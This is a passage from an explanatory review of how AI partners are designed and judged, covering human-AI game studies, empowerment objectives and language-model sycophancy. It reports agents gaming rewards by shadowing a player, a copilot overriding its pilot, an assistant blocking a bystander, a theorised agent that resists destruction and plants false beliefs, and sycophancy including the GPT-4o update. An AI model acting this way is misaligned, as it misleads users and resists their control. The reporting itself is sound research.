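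With ten possible pairings, each entry reflects the choices of about 29 people. That is enough to trust that people generally rejected Ignorant, which appeared in four of the pairings, but the evidence for the order among the considerate agents is weaker.

The change in how people judged Bottom-Feeder shows that they did not welcome every kind of deference. With few targets, it behaves almost like Omit, because there is little left to choose from once the person's targets are off limits. With many targets, it passes over valuable ones to collect those worth little. In that case, people chose Omit over Bottom-Feeder 84 per cent of the time and rated Bottom-Feeder as less competent than even Ignorant. They evidently cared about performance, at least enough to want the agent to use its own time sensibly.

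Participants seem to have disliked Ignorant even though they understood what it was doing. The agents did not differ on "I understood the bot's intentions", but participants rated Ignorant differently from the others on every other statement. With few targets, they rated it as competent as Divide and Delay, so they did not think it useless.

Participants' written comments were mostly about teamwork. One wrote that Omit "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate", because it turned away from a target when the participant chose that target. Another liked that Divide stayed in a different part of the circle, so they did not feel crowded or pressured. Four raters sorted the comments into positive and negative, and three matched them to the questionnaire statements. The comments about Ignorant mostly described a poor teammate.

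### What predicted a choice

To find out which differences between two agents went with a preference, Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for analysing comparisons between pairs. The model gives each agent a utility U, a number that represents how attractive it is, and relates the choice between agents X and Y to the difference:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = U_X - U_Y$$

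If the utilities are equal, each agent has an even chance. A lead of 1 for X gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Nobody can observe utility directly, so the researchers replaced it with a weighted sum of things they could measure:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i \,(X_i - Y_i)$$

X_i and Y_i are the two agents' values for feature i, such as the person's score when playing with each. The weight β_i measures how much a difference in that feature changes the odds when the other features stay the same. The constant β_0 represents any tendency to choose the agent the person met first.

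One model used five features from the record of the game: the person's score, the agent's score, the score inequality, the number of steals and the number of times the players' paths crossed. A steal is when the agent catches a target that the person was pursuing first. The Ignorant agent stole most often, as expected from its design. The table gives each feature's weight, with the Bayes factor for including it in brackets.

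| Feature | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 0.26 (1.2) | 0.13 (1.3) |
| Agent's score | 0.33 (1.4) | 0.06 (0.8) |
| Score inequality | −0.30 (7.1) | −0.47 (272) |
| Steals | −0.75 (8,102) | −0.20 (2.5) |
| Path crossings | −0.05 (1.0) | 0.00 (0.6) |

People tended to reject the agent with the larger gap between its score and theirs, and the evidence for this was much stronger when there were many targets. Steals were the best predictor of which agent they rejected when there were few targets, but the evidence about steals was weak when there were many, perhaps because someone who loses one target can soon find another.

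Neither the person's score nor the agent's score predicted the choice, and Mayer and colleagues conclude that performance did not drive preferences. Their Bayes factors for the two scores range from 0.8 to 1.4, which is too close to 1 to support so firm a conclusion.

### Whether people dislike inequality

Mayer and colleagues attribute the role of the score gap to inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Economists use it to explain why people often turn down an unfair share of a sum of money, even when refusing leaves them with nothing. The researchers describe their study as the first to show the effect in human–AI collaboration.

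The comparison with money is loose, however. In the first experiment, points earned people no money, and every point the agent caught counted for the person's team, so a person who fell behind the agent lost no money and had only contributed less. The researchers similarly interpreted their result as a preference for agents that allow a meaningful contribution. The separate scores on the screen may also have drawn attention to a gap that people would hardly notice in other tasks.

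A simpler explanation is that people like to score points themselves. Write S_H for the person's score and S_A for the agent's. Whenever the agent is ahead, the inequality is

$$|S_H - S_A| = S_A - S_H$$

so it can shrink because the person scores more or because the agent scores less. The three features then contain only two separate pieces of information, and a wish to score more can appear in the model as a dislike of the gap. This weakens the claim that inequality mattered and the scores did not.

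Rounds in which the person was ahead are more informative, because someone who dislikes inequality itself should also mind being ahead, while someone who likes scoring points should not. The researchers found that being ahead affected people's choices less than being behind, and they suggest that people may prefer to lead the team. This result is also consistent with inequality aversion, since people often object more to having less than others than to having more, so it does not decide between the two explanations.

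The comparison between Omit and Delay comes closest to a controlled test. Both agents leave the person's targets alone, and they differ only in a pause that the researchers added to Delay to bring its performance closer to the person's. With few targets, people scored more with Delay than with any other agent. Yet 77 per cent chose Omit over Delay when targets were few, and 65 per cent did when there were many, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly wanted a smaller gap or a larger contribution of their own. Few people made this comparison, and the pause may have annoyed them by making the agent look slow. Even so, the result suggests that slowing an agent down to its partner's level is a poor way to make it likable.

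The ratings do not clearly support the idea that people wanted to outdo the agent. Agreement with "I contributed more to the team's performance" did not reliably predict a choice, and with few targets its weight was negative (−0.31, Bayes factor 2.7). People may still have wanted to take part, since they can value a meaningful share of the work without wanting the larger share.

The case against stealing is more straightforward because it rests on a specific action that participants could see and fits what they wrote about competition and teamwork. However, Mayer and colleagues did not vary steals separately. The Ignorant agent differed from the other four in its steals, its own score and its effect on the person's score, so some of the weight on steals may reflect the other two differences.

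### Ratings made next to a choice

A second model predicted choices much better by using the eight ratings instead of the measurements from the game. The researchers fitted each model to 90 per cent of the choices, tested it on the other 10 per cent and repeated this until they had tested every choice. The model based on measurements predicted 62 per cent of choices correctly at both settings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model based on ratings predicted 84 per cent correctly with few targets and 81 per cent with many.

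The ratings that best predicted people's choices depended on the number of targets. With few targets, the strongest predictors were whether the person and the bot had been a team and had a similar playing style. With many targets, the strongest was whether the bot had been fun to play with, followed by whether it had been easy to play with. A similar style and the feeling that the bot understood the person's intentions helped predict choices in both settings. People seldom mentioned fun, ease or style in their comments, so the reasons they gave were not always the ones that best predicted their choices.

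The ratings unsurprisingly did better than the count of steals. A participant who has just rated one bot as more fun to play with than another is likely to say they prefer playing with it, because the two answers express almost the same judgement. The difference between 62 and 84 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much people care about teamwork as opposed to points.

Answering the questionnaire first might also have influenced participants' choices by drawing their attention to teamwork. Mayer and colleagues tested this in the second experiment, where each participant rated the agents before choosing in one half of the session and after choosing in the other. The ratings predicted 78 per cent of choices when they came first and 79 per cent when they came second. The measurements from the game predicted 62 per cent either way. So the questionnaire probably did not create the preferences.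 But people may rate an agent more highly to justify having chosen it, so ratings and choices are not independent even when the choice comes first. A stricter test would predict a person's choice from other people's ratings.

The order in which people played with the agents affected which one they picked. They leaned towards the first one when they chose after filling in the questionnaire, and towards the more recent one when they chose straight away. In the first experiment with many targets, the model's estimate implies that someone who rated both agents identically would pick the first about three times in four. The researchers balanced the order, so the effect did not favour any one agent, but it suggests that some preferences were slight.

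### A bonus for the team score

The second experiment also gave participants a reason to care about the score: it paid them an extra $2 if their total team score over the four rounds was in the top half for their condition. Of the 93 participants, 40 earned it. Participants chose Omit in 74 per cent of its pairings, Bottom-Feeder in 59, Delay in 43, Divide in 42 and Ignorant in 31.

In the first experiment, with both settings combined, the figures were 64 per cent for Omit, 59 for Divide and 22 for Ignorant. Mayer and colleagues report strong evidence that Omit had become more popular and Divide less popular, but no clear evidence of change for the other agents. They suggest the money may have drawn people towards an agent that was both considerate and good at the game. They conclude that people's preferences are resilient to modest incentives.

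The bonus was a weak test of this because it rewarded people for playing well, not for choosing a good partner, and the choice was only a stated preference. The researchers also compared people only with others in the same condition, so that nobody was disadvantaged by being given weaker agents. People could therefore pick the less effective agent without reducing their bonus.

Comparing the two experiments is also risky because the researchers recruited the groups separately and the second was older, with an average age of 43 compared with 35. If the pairings were balanced, each agent took part in only about 74 choices in the second experiment, and the rise in Omit's share amounts to about seven of them. The reported Bayes factor of more than 100 seems high for such a small change. The paper's combined figures for the first experiment are also inconsistent with its figures for each setting.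 It gives 58 per cent for Delay, although people chose Delay in 50 per cent of pairings at one setting and 54 per cent at the other, and its figure of 49 per cent for Bottom-Feeder is too low by a similar amount. The second experiment does repeat the main finding that people liked Omit most and Ignorant least, but how much difference the money made remains unclear.

### The missing opponent

Supporters of training on the task score could fairly object that Ignorant does not represent their approach. An agent trained with varied partners would also often leave the person's target alone, because racing for a target the person is about to catch wastes time.

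Omit also had information about the person that Ignorant lacked, so the experiment varied the agent's information together with how considerately it behaved. The results show that people prefer an agent that respects their intentions to one that has no information about those intentions, but they do not show that people would prefer Omit to an agent that is given their target but uses it only to raise the team score.

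The two agents would differ when the person chases a target that they cannot reach, because Omit would leave it and the other agent would take it. Mayer and colleagues would count taking it as a steal, as they would if the agent snatched a target just before the person got there. It is unclear from their results whether people resent both equally. A person might be glad that the agent saved points they were about to lose, or might still feel pushed aside. The answer matters a good deal for this view, because a rule like Omit's loses the team points when the person cannot reach the target.

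Omit's rule also depends on the click, which identifies the person's goal exactly. In a kitchen or a workshop, the agent would have to infer the goal from the person's movements and would sometimes be wrong. It would then lose points by leaving room for a plan the person does not have, without making anyone feel respected.

Making room may also mean giving up more performance as agents improve. In a talk in February 2026, Mark Steyvers, senior author on the study by Mayer and colleagues, argued that as AI systems increasingly outperform people, there are fewer opportunities for the two to achieve more together than either could alone. He also listed a meaningful human contribution among the things that people value in an AI partner. A very capable agent may be able to leave room for that contribution only by holding back from something it could do better than the person.

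A fixed rule doesn't account for how much the person gains from the room it leaves, or for what is lost by leaving it. UC Irvine's *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025) describes a project by Steyvers and a computer scientist that aims to build more flexible AI systems, which can "reason about their impact on users' experience". McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, instead let the person decide. Their learning method, Behavior Shaping, produces an agent whose behaviour the person can control directly during a task in a shared workspace. In one experiment they hid the controls and checked whether the method still produced effective partners compared with self-play, and in another they let people use the controls. With such controls, a designer doesn't have to decide in advance whether people want half of the area to themselves or only the target they are chasing,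 but the person has to manage the agent as well as do their own share of the task.

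## The view that agents should be rewarded for the person's own goals

A designer can include people's own goals in the agent's reward, so that the agent learns when giving way or helping is worthwhile. An agent that follows a fixed rule gives everyone the same room to act, whatever their goals. The argument for including these goals is that people want more from a shared task than its result. Someone who joins a team game wants the team to win but also wants to play well, and may care more about playing well.

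Gao and colleagues at the Chinese games company Tencent found some evidence of this in Honor of Kings, a mobile game in which two teams of five fight to destroy the crystal in each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five things they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, a measure of individual performance, received the most votes, ahead of winning. The other favourites were taking part in team fights, highlights such as killing several opponents in quick succession, and collecting resources.

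People who rely on machines for practical help can have similar priorities. *SAPS* (2026), a paper on remotely operated robots, cites a study of 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Some participants preferred keeping control to getting the best task performance.

### Credit for what the person would have done anyway

The simplest way to include such goals is to add them to the task reward, which gives the objective J = E[G + αG^H] from the first section. For Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues built the person's return G^H from the four most popular personal goals and set α to 2. For example, the player earned 1 point for killing an opponent, lost 1 for dying and earned 2 for a highlight.

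But a good player earns many of these points without help. If an agent happens to be nearby at the time, the learning algorithm credits whatever the agent was doing, and the agent does more of it. Working out which actions deserve credit for a reward is known as the credit assignment problem.

To see how serious it was, Gao and colleagues trained an agent directly on the combined reward. They started from Wukong, an agent that Tencent had trained to win. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that Tencent's 2020 system won 95.2 per cent of 42 matches against professional players. After the extra training, the agent followed its teammate, at this stage a human model with the skill of a strong player, for the entire match. The teammate did better on the personal goals, but the team's win rate fell so far that the researchers did not test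 this agent with people. The map has three lanes to attack and defend, so a team whose agents all follow one player probably leaves much of it unguarded.

The agents may have followed the player partly because of a badly chosen reward, and not only because of misplaced credit. One of the personal rewards depended on the percentage of players taking part in a team fight, and agents can raise that percentage just by staying close to the player.

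### Rewarding only the gain

Gao and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, a two-stage training method that estimates what the person would have achieved without special help and rewards the agent only for improving on that.

In the first, the researchers leave Wukong unchanged and have it play with the human model. A network learns from these matches to predict the personal return the player will earn from each situation s onward. This prediction, V₀(s), is the baseline.

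In the second stage, the agent starts to learn. The gain from an action a is the player's expected return after that action, minus the baseline:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G^H \mid s, a\right] - V_0(s)$$

Suppose a player in some situation usually goes on to earn 3 points, but earns 5 when the agent comes over to help. The gain from helping is 2. If the agent only stands nearby and the player earns 3 points, the gain is 0.

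Another network estimates the average gain in each situation, counting only actions with a positive gain. The algorithm subtracts this average from the gain of the action the agent took. If the average in the example is 1.5, helping counts as +0.5 and standing nearby as −1.5. The algorithm then multiplies the result by α and adds it to a similar measure of how much the action helped the team to win.

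Training only with the human model made the agent worse at winning. The researchers therefore trained it with the human model in half of the matches and in all-agent teams playing to win in the other half. An extra input to the agent's network, called the task gate, is 1 in matches with the human model and 0 in the others, so the agent can learn both ways of playing. The agent also receives a summary of the player's recent behaviour, which it can use to adapt to that player.

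It is unclear why this works. In the standard theory of this kind of learning, subtracting a number that depends on the situation but not on the action reduces the noise in learning without changing its average direction. The baseline and the average gain are both such numbers, and the agent that followed people around had its own baseline. Filtering out actions with no gain could make a more fundamental difference. The paper's text describes such a filter for the agent's own learning, but its pseudocode applies the filter only to the network that estimates the average gain. The improvement could come from the filter or simply from less noise, and the experiments do not separate the two.

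### The test in Honor of Kings

The 30 players from the survey then tried the agents. Half ranked in the top 1 per cent of players and the others in the top 30 per cent. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, either all Wukong or all trained on human gain, without knowing which. The opposing team was always four Wukong agents and the human model. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them down to the level of strong human players. Participants earned $5 a match and another $2 for a win.

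The table shows the averages. The last two rows are ratings from 1 to 5, which participants gave after each match.

| Measure | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
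| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups did better on all four personal goals with the new agent. With its help, the weaker group did better than the stronger group had with Wukong. Both groups also won less often, though a drop of this size might be due to chance, a possibility discussed in a later section. Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lost matches.

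Participants also rated the new agent's behaviour as more reasonable than that of the Wukong agents, even though the Wukong agents won more often. The ratings were 4.06 to 2.81 in the stronger group and 3.60 to 2.03 in the weaker one. In one match, a Wukong agent competed with the player for a monster that yields resources, while in the same situation the new agent left the monster to the player. One participant wrote that the Wukong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

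The instructions may have widened the difference in ratings. The researchers told participants that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, but Wukong was not trained to do this. Participants may have rated it lower because it did not give the help they had been told to expect.

A more important limitation is that Wukong had trained only in teams of agents, whereas the new agent had also practised with a human model and received information about its teammate's habits. The Overcooked studies found that practice with human-like partners can make an agent a better partner even when the reward is only the score. Gao and colleagues did not give people an agent that had trained with the human model but was rewarded only for winning, so some of the improvement might have come without any reward for personal goals.

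The agent also pursued the same four goals for everyone. The researchers chose these goals by vote and say they did not aim to infer people's goals accurately. A player who cares about staying alive but not about highlights would get much the same help as everyone else.

### Helping only while the team is doing well

Helping the player can make the team lose matches, so Gao and colleagues added a switch. Wukong's original network estimates how well the match is going for the team. When this estimate, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is above a threshold ξ, the switch sets the task gate to 1 and the agent helps the player with personal goals. Otherwise, it sets the gate to 0 and the agent plays to win. The agent always helps when ξ = 0 and never helps when ξ = 1.

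The researchers tested the switch only with the human model. Raising the threshold increased the win rate but reduced what the player achieved personally, so the switch lets someone choose a compromise between the two but doesn't remove the trade-off. Changing α has a similar effect, but when α was too large, the team lost so often that the player's MVP score fell as well.

A high threshold might also suit some players better than others. The weaker group lost about two thirds of its matches, so its players would probably spend more time below the threshold and receive less help.

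### When nobody has listed the goals

To reward an agent for human gain, the designer must know which goals matter and measure progress towards them. In a game, the program counts kills and resources. A household robot has no such record, and the people it works for may want things its designer never considered.

The agent can try to infer the goal. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The algorithm learns to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses both predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

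A standard learning algorithm had failed at this because of another credit problem. The shared reward depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, so it was a weak signal of whether the assistant had helped, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

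With the new algorithm, people needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The study counts every action saved as a benefit, which makes sense if the person wants a finished house but might not if they play Minecraft because they enjoy building.

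### Rewarding the agent for widening the person's options

Another approach avoids guessing goals altogether and rewards the agent for making more outcomes available to the person. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} \; I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here A is a sequence of T actions that the person might take from state s, and S_T is the resulting state. The mutual information I measures how much one learns about the resulting state by knowing the actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions p(A) for choosing the sequence. If the outcome of every sequence is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. It is 0 bits if they end up in the same state whatever they do, 1 bit if they can choose between two states and 2 bits if they can choose between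 four.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. The robot can work out, without knowing where the person is going, that opening the small door or the second of the two equivalent doors would not let the person reach anywhere new.

A simulation compared an assistant that increases the person's empowerment with one that infers their goal. Four heavy blocks surrounded the person, and the assistant could move them. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, the goal-inferring assistant always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was not among the candidates, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the spot the person wanted to reach. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed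 4.8 steps.

Du and colleagues also ran what they believe was the first successful test of empowerment with real users. Twenty people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot program that could change their commands but was not given the landing site's location. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers gave the copilot an extra reward based on how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the extra reward (p < 0.0001).

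The new copilot helped mainly by keeping the craft steady. People also rated it higher on whether they had enough control (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one that has landed. Landing means giving up options, so an agent rewarded only for keeping options open will resist a person who wants to land.

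*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) later narrowed the measure to what the person actually does. It uses effective empowerment, the information that the person's current action carries about future states, given how they and the agent already behave. An agent can learn to estimate this from experience, even in a game as complicated as Overcooked. The paper proves that increasing effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward, provided that the agent looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are rarely spread so evenly, because people want some states, such as a finished meal, much more often than others.

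### Assistants that stop at the next decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. The researchers reasoned that predictable code contains few of the programmer's own decisions. An assistant that writes the predictable part and then stops leaves the programmer at a point where their next choice matters.

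To create training examples, they cut an existing program at a random place and asked a language model how likely the text after the cut was. They kept the longest continuation ℓ that satisfied

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

and trained the assistant to write exactly that much. In the study with people, η was 4, so a continuation could go on until the model gave it a probability of less than 1 in 16. The method needs no ratings and no list of goals. It is only a rough version of empowerment, because it uses the unpredictability of the text as an upper limit on how much the programmer's choice affects what follows.

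Eighteen people each worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with this assistant and for 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model, which could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was in use. Afterwards, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained one's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant.

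People may simply have liked being interrupted less. The study did not include an assistant that made equally few and short suggestions for some other reason, so it can't separate the effect of stopping at the right place from that of stopping early. In simulations with a larger language model as the programmer, though, Ellis and colleagues' assistant led to more correct programs than others that had learned to write short or random lengths of code. But all the problems came from programming competitions, and the assistant only completed text, so the results are weak evidence about agents that write whole programs by themselves.

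Whether help empowers someone also depends on how far ahead one looks. An assistant that writes the routine parts of a task saves a professional time, but a student may need to practise those parts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes requests for guidance on coursework and scores models highly when they help the student without revealing the answer. Users may not reward such restraint. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

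### Other people's options

In Honor of Kings, four agents served one human player, so helping that player could not disadvantage any other person. If the team had included two people, leaving a monster for one would have meant withholding it from the other.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a similar conflict. A user and a bystander each walked to goals on a small grid, and an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, compared with an assistant that acted at random, in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game.

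The assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, while one that increased the user's empowerment did so in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The second expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

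They also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only version had harmed the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Nobody has run this experiment with people, who might complain, move out of the way or retaliate.

Another objection is to the measure itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that relabelling can leave the mutual information unchanged while reducing the chance of working out the intended goal to zero. For example, if someone rewired a lift's buttons at random so that each still led to a different floor, a passenger's empowerment would be as high as before, but anyone who trusted the labels would get out at the wrong floor.

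Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure a person's power by how reliably they can reach a wide range of possible goals:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

C_g is the probability that person h would attain goal g if they wanted to, reduced if it would take a long time. The suggested value of ζ is 2. Someone who can reach any of four goals immediately and with certainty has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and their power is 0 bits, the same as for someone with a single certain option. The probabilities come from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. An agent using this measure would avoid offering so many options that people choose badly, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order.

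For several people, the agent would maximise a total that gives the most weight to whoever has the least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

In this formula, ξ sets how strongly the agent avoids inequality and is unrelated to the threshold in Honor of Kings. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1, while one with 3 bits and one with 1 bit give about 0.68. The agent would therefore not normally make one person more powerful if doing so took the same number of bits from someone weaker.

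Heitzig and Potham have so far worked out the consequences only in theory, and they expect some to be unwelcome. Their agent would usually let people pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to reach.

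## The view that being liked is the wrong target

The main objection to judging agents by how much people like them is that people may be happy with an agent that misleads them, as long as they do not find out. An assistant can earn a good rating by solving a problem or by falsely telling the user there is none, and the rating does not show which it did. Critics of approval as a goal want an agent to serve a person's real interest, roughly what the person would want if they knew the facts and the consequences, even when this pleases them less.

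Most of the evidence for this view comes from language-model assistants and concerns sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This is because people who ask a language model about a medical symptom or a quarrel usually cannot check the answer, and often ask for that reason, whereas flattery achieves little in a cooperative game because the players can see the score.

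### When people prefer the worse advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

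The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which took their side, and others to one that did not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also gave the model higher ratings for quality and trust, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 per cent higher. A company that chose between the two models by these ratings would release the sycophantic one.

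The other model disapproved of what the person had done, and the study had no neutral model, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers also measured people's intentions, not whether they made up with anyone. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in the position of someone Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, and the effects were larger.

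Those experiments also show a problem for the critics. If a person's approval does not define their interest, someone else has to define it, and in these experiments that was the majority on an internet forum. This is less of a problem for factual questions, where an assistant's answer can be right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

### How training on approval comes to reward agreement

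Companies train many assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score, and the language model then learns to write replies that score highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly.

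Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised form of the training, the probability of reply y to message x changes from π₀ to

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20 per cent of its replies, and that each agreeing reply scores one point more than each correction. Training raises that share to 40 per cent with β = 1 and to 65 per cent with β = 2. If corrections score one point more instead, training with β = 1 lowers the share to 8 per cent. Training can amplify or suppress sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply scores higher.

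The difference in reward comes from the people who compared the replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Mayer and colleagues also used, this difference equals the log-odds that they choose the agreeing reply. When the odds vary from pair to pair, what matters is the average of the log-odds:

$$B = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{choose the agreeing reply})}{P(\text{choose the correction})}$$

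If B is positive, the reward model favours agreement on average. B can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth. B is then about −0.09, because the strong preference for the correction in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

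Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

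Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep the share of agreeing replies at 20 per cent. However, training would need a program to detect such replies, and the model might evade detection by supporting a false claim through what it leaves out.

People may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies. They did not test this, but ChatGPT users do judge replies to their own messages when they give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

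### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to bring back the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

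The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, more recent data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, covering whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its guidelines and liked by users. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

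The problem got through every stage of testing. OpenAI's standard tests, which covered maths, coding and personality among other things, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not specifically checking for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked it. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

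Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block a release over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

This case strongly supports the critics, since user ratings probably helped cause the problem and then helped hide it. But the evidence is OpenAI's own early assessment, which does not include figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI also did not give up on ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

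The update also contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. The company's first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to change the model's training and instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. It also acknowledged that no single default personality can suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

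### Training models to sound warm

AI laboratories want their assistants to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note that OpenAI asked for "empathetic" and "engaging" models in its February 2025 Model Spec, and that in 2024 Anthropic described a "warm relationship" with users. The researchers tested whether a model can become warmer without becoming less accurate.

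For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts. They told GPT-4o to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", and published the instructions with the preprint. They then trained five models on the new replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

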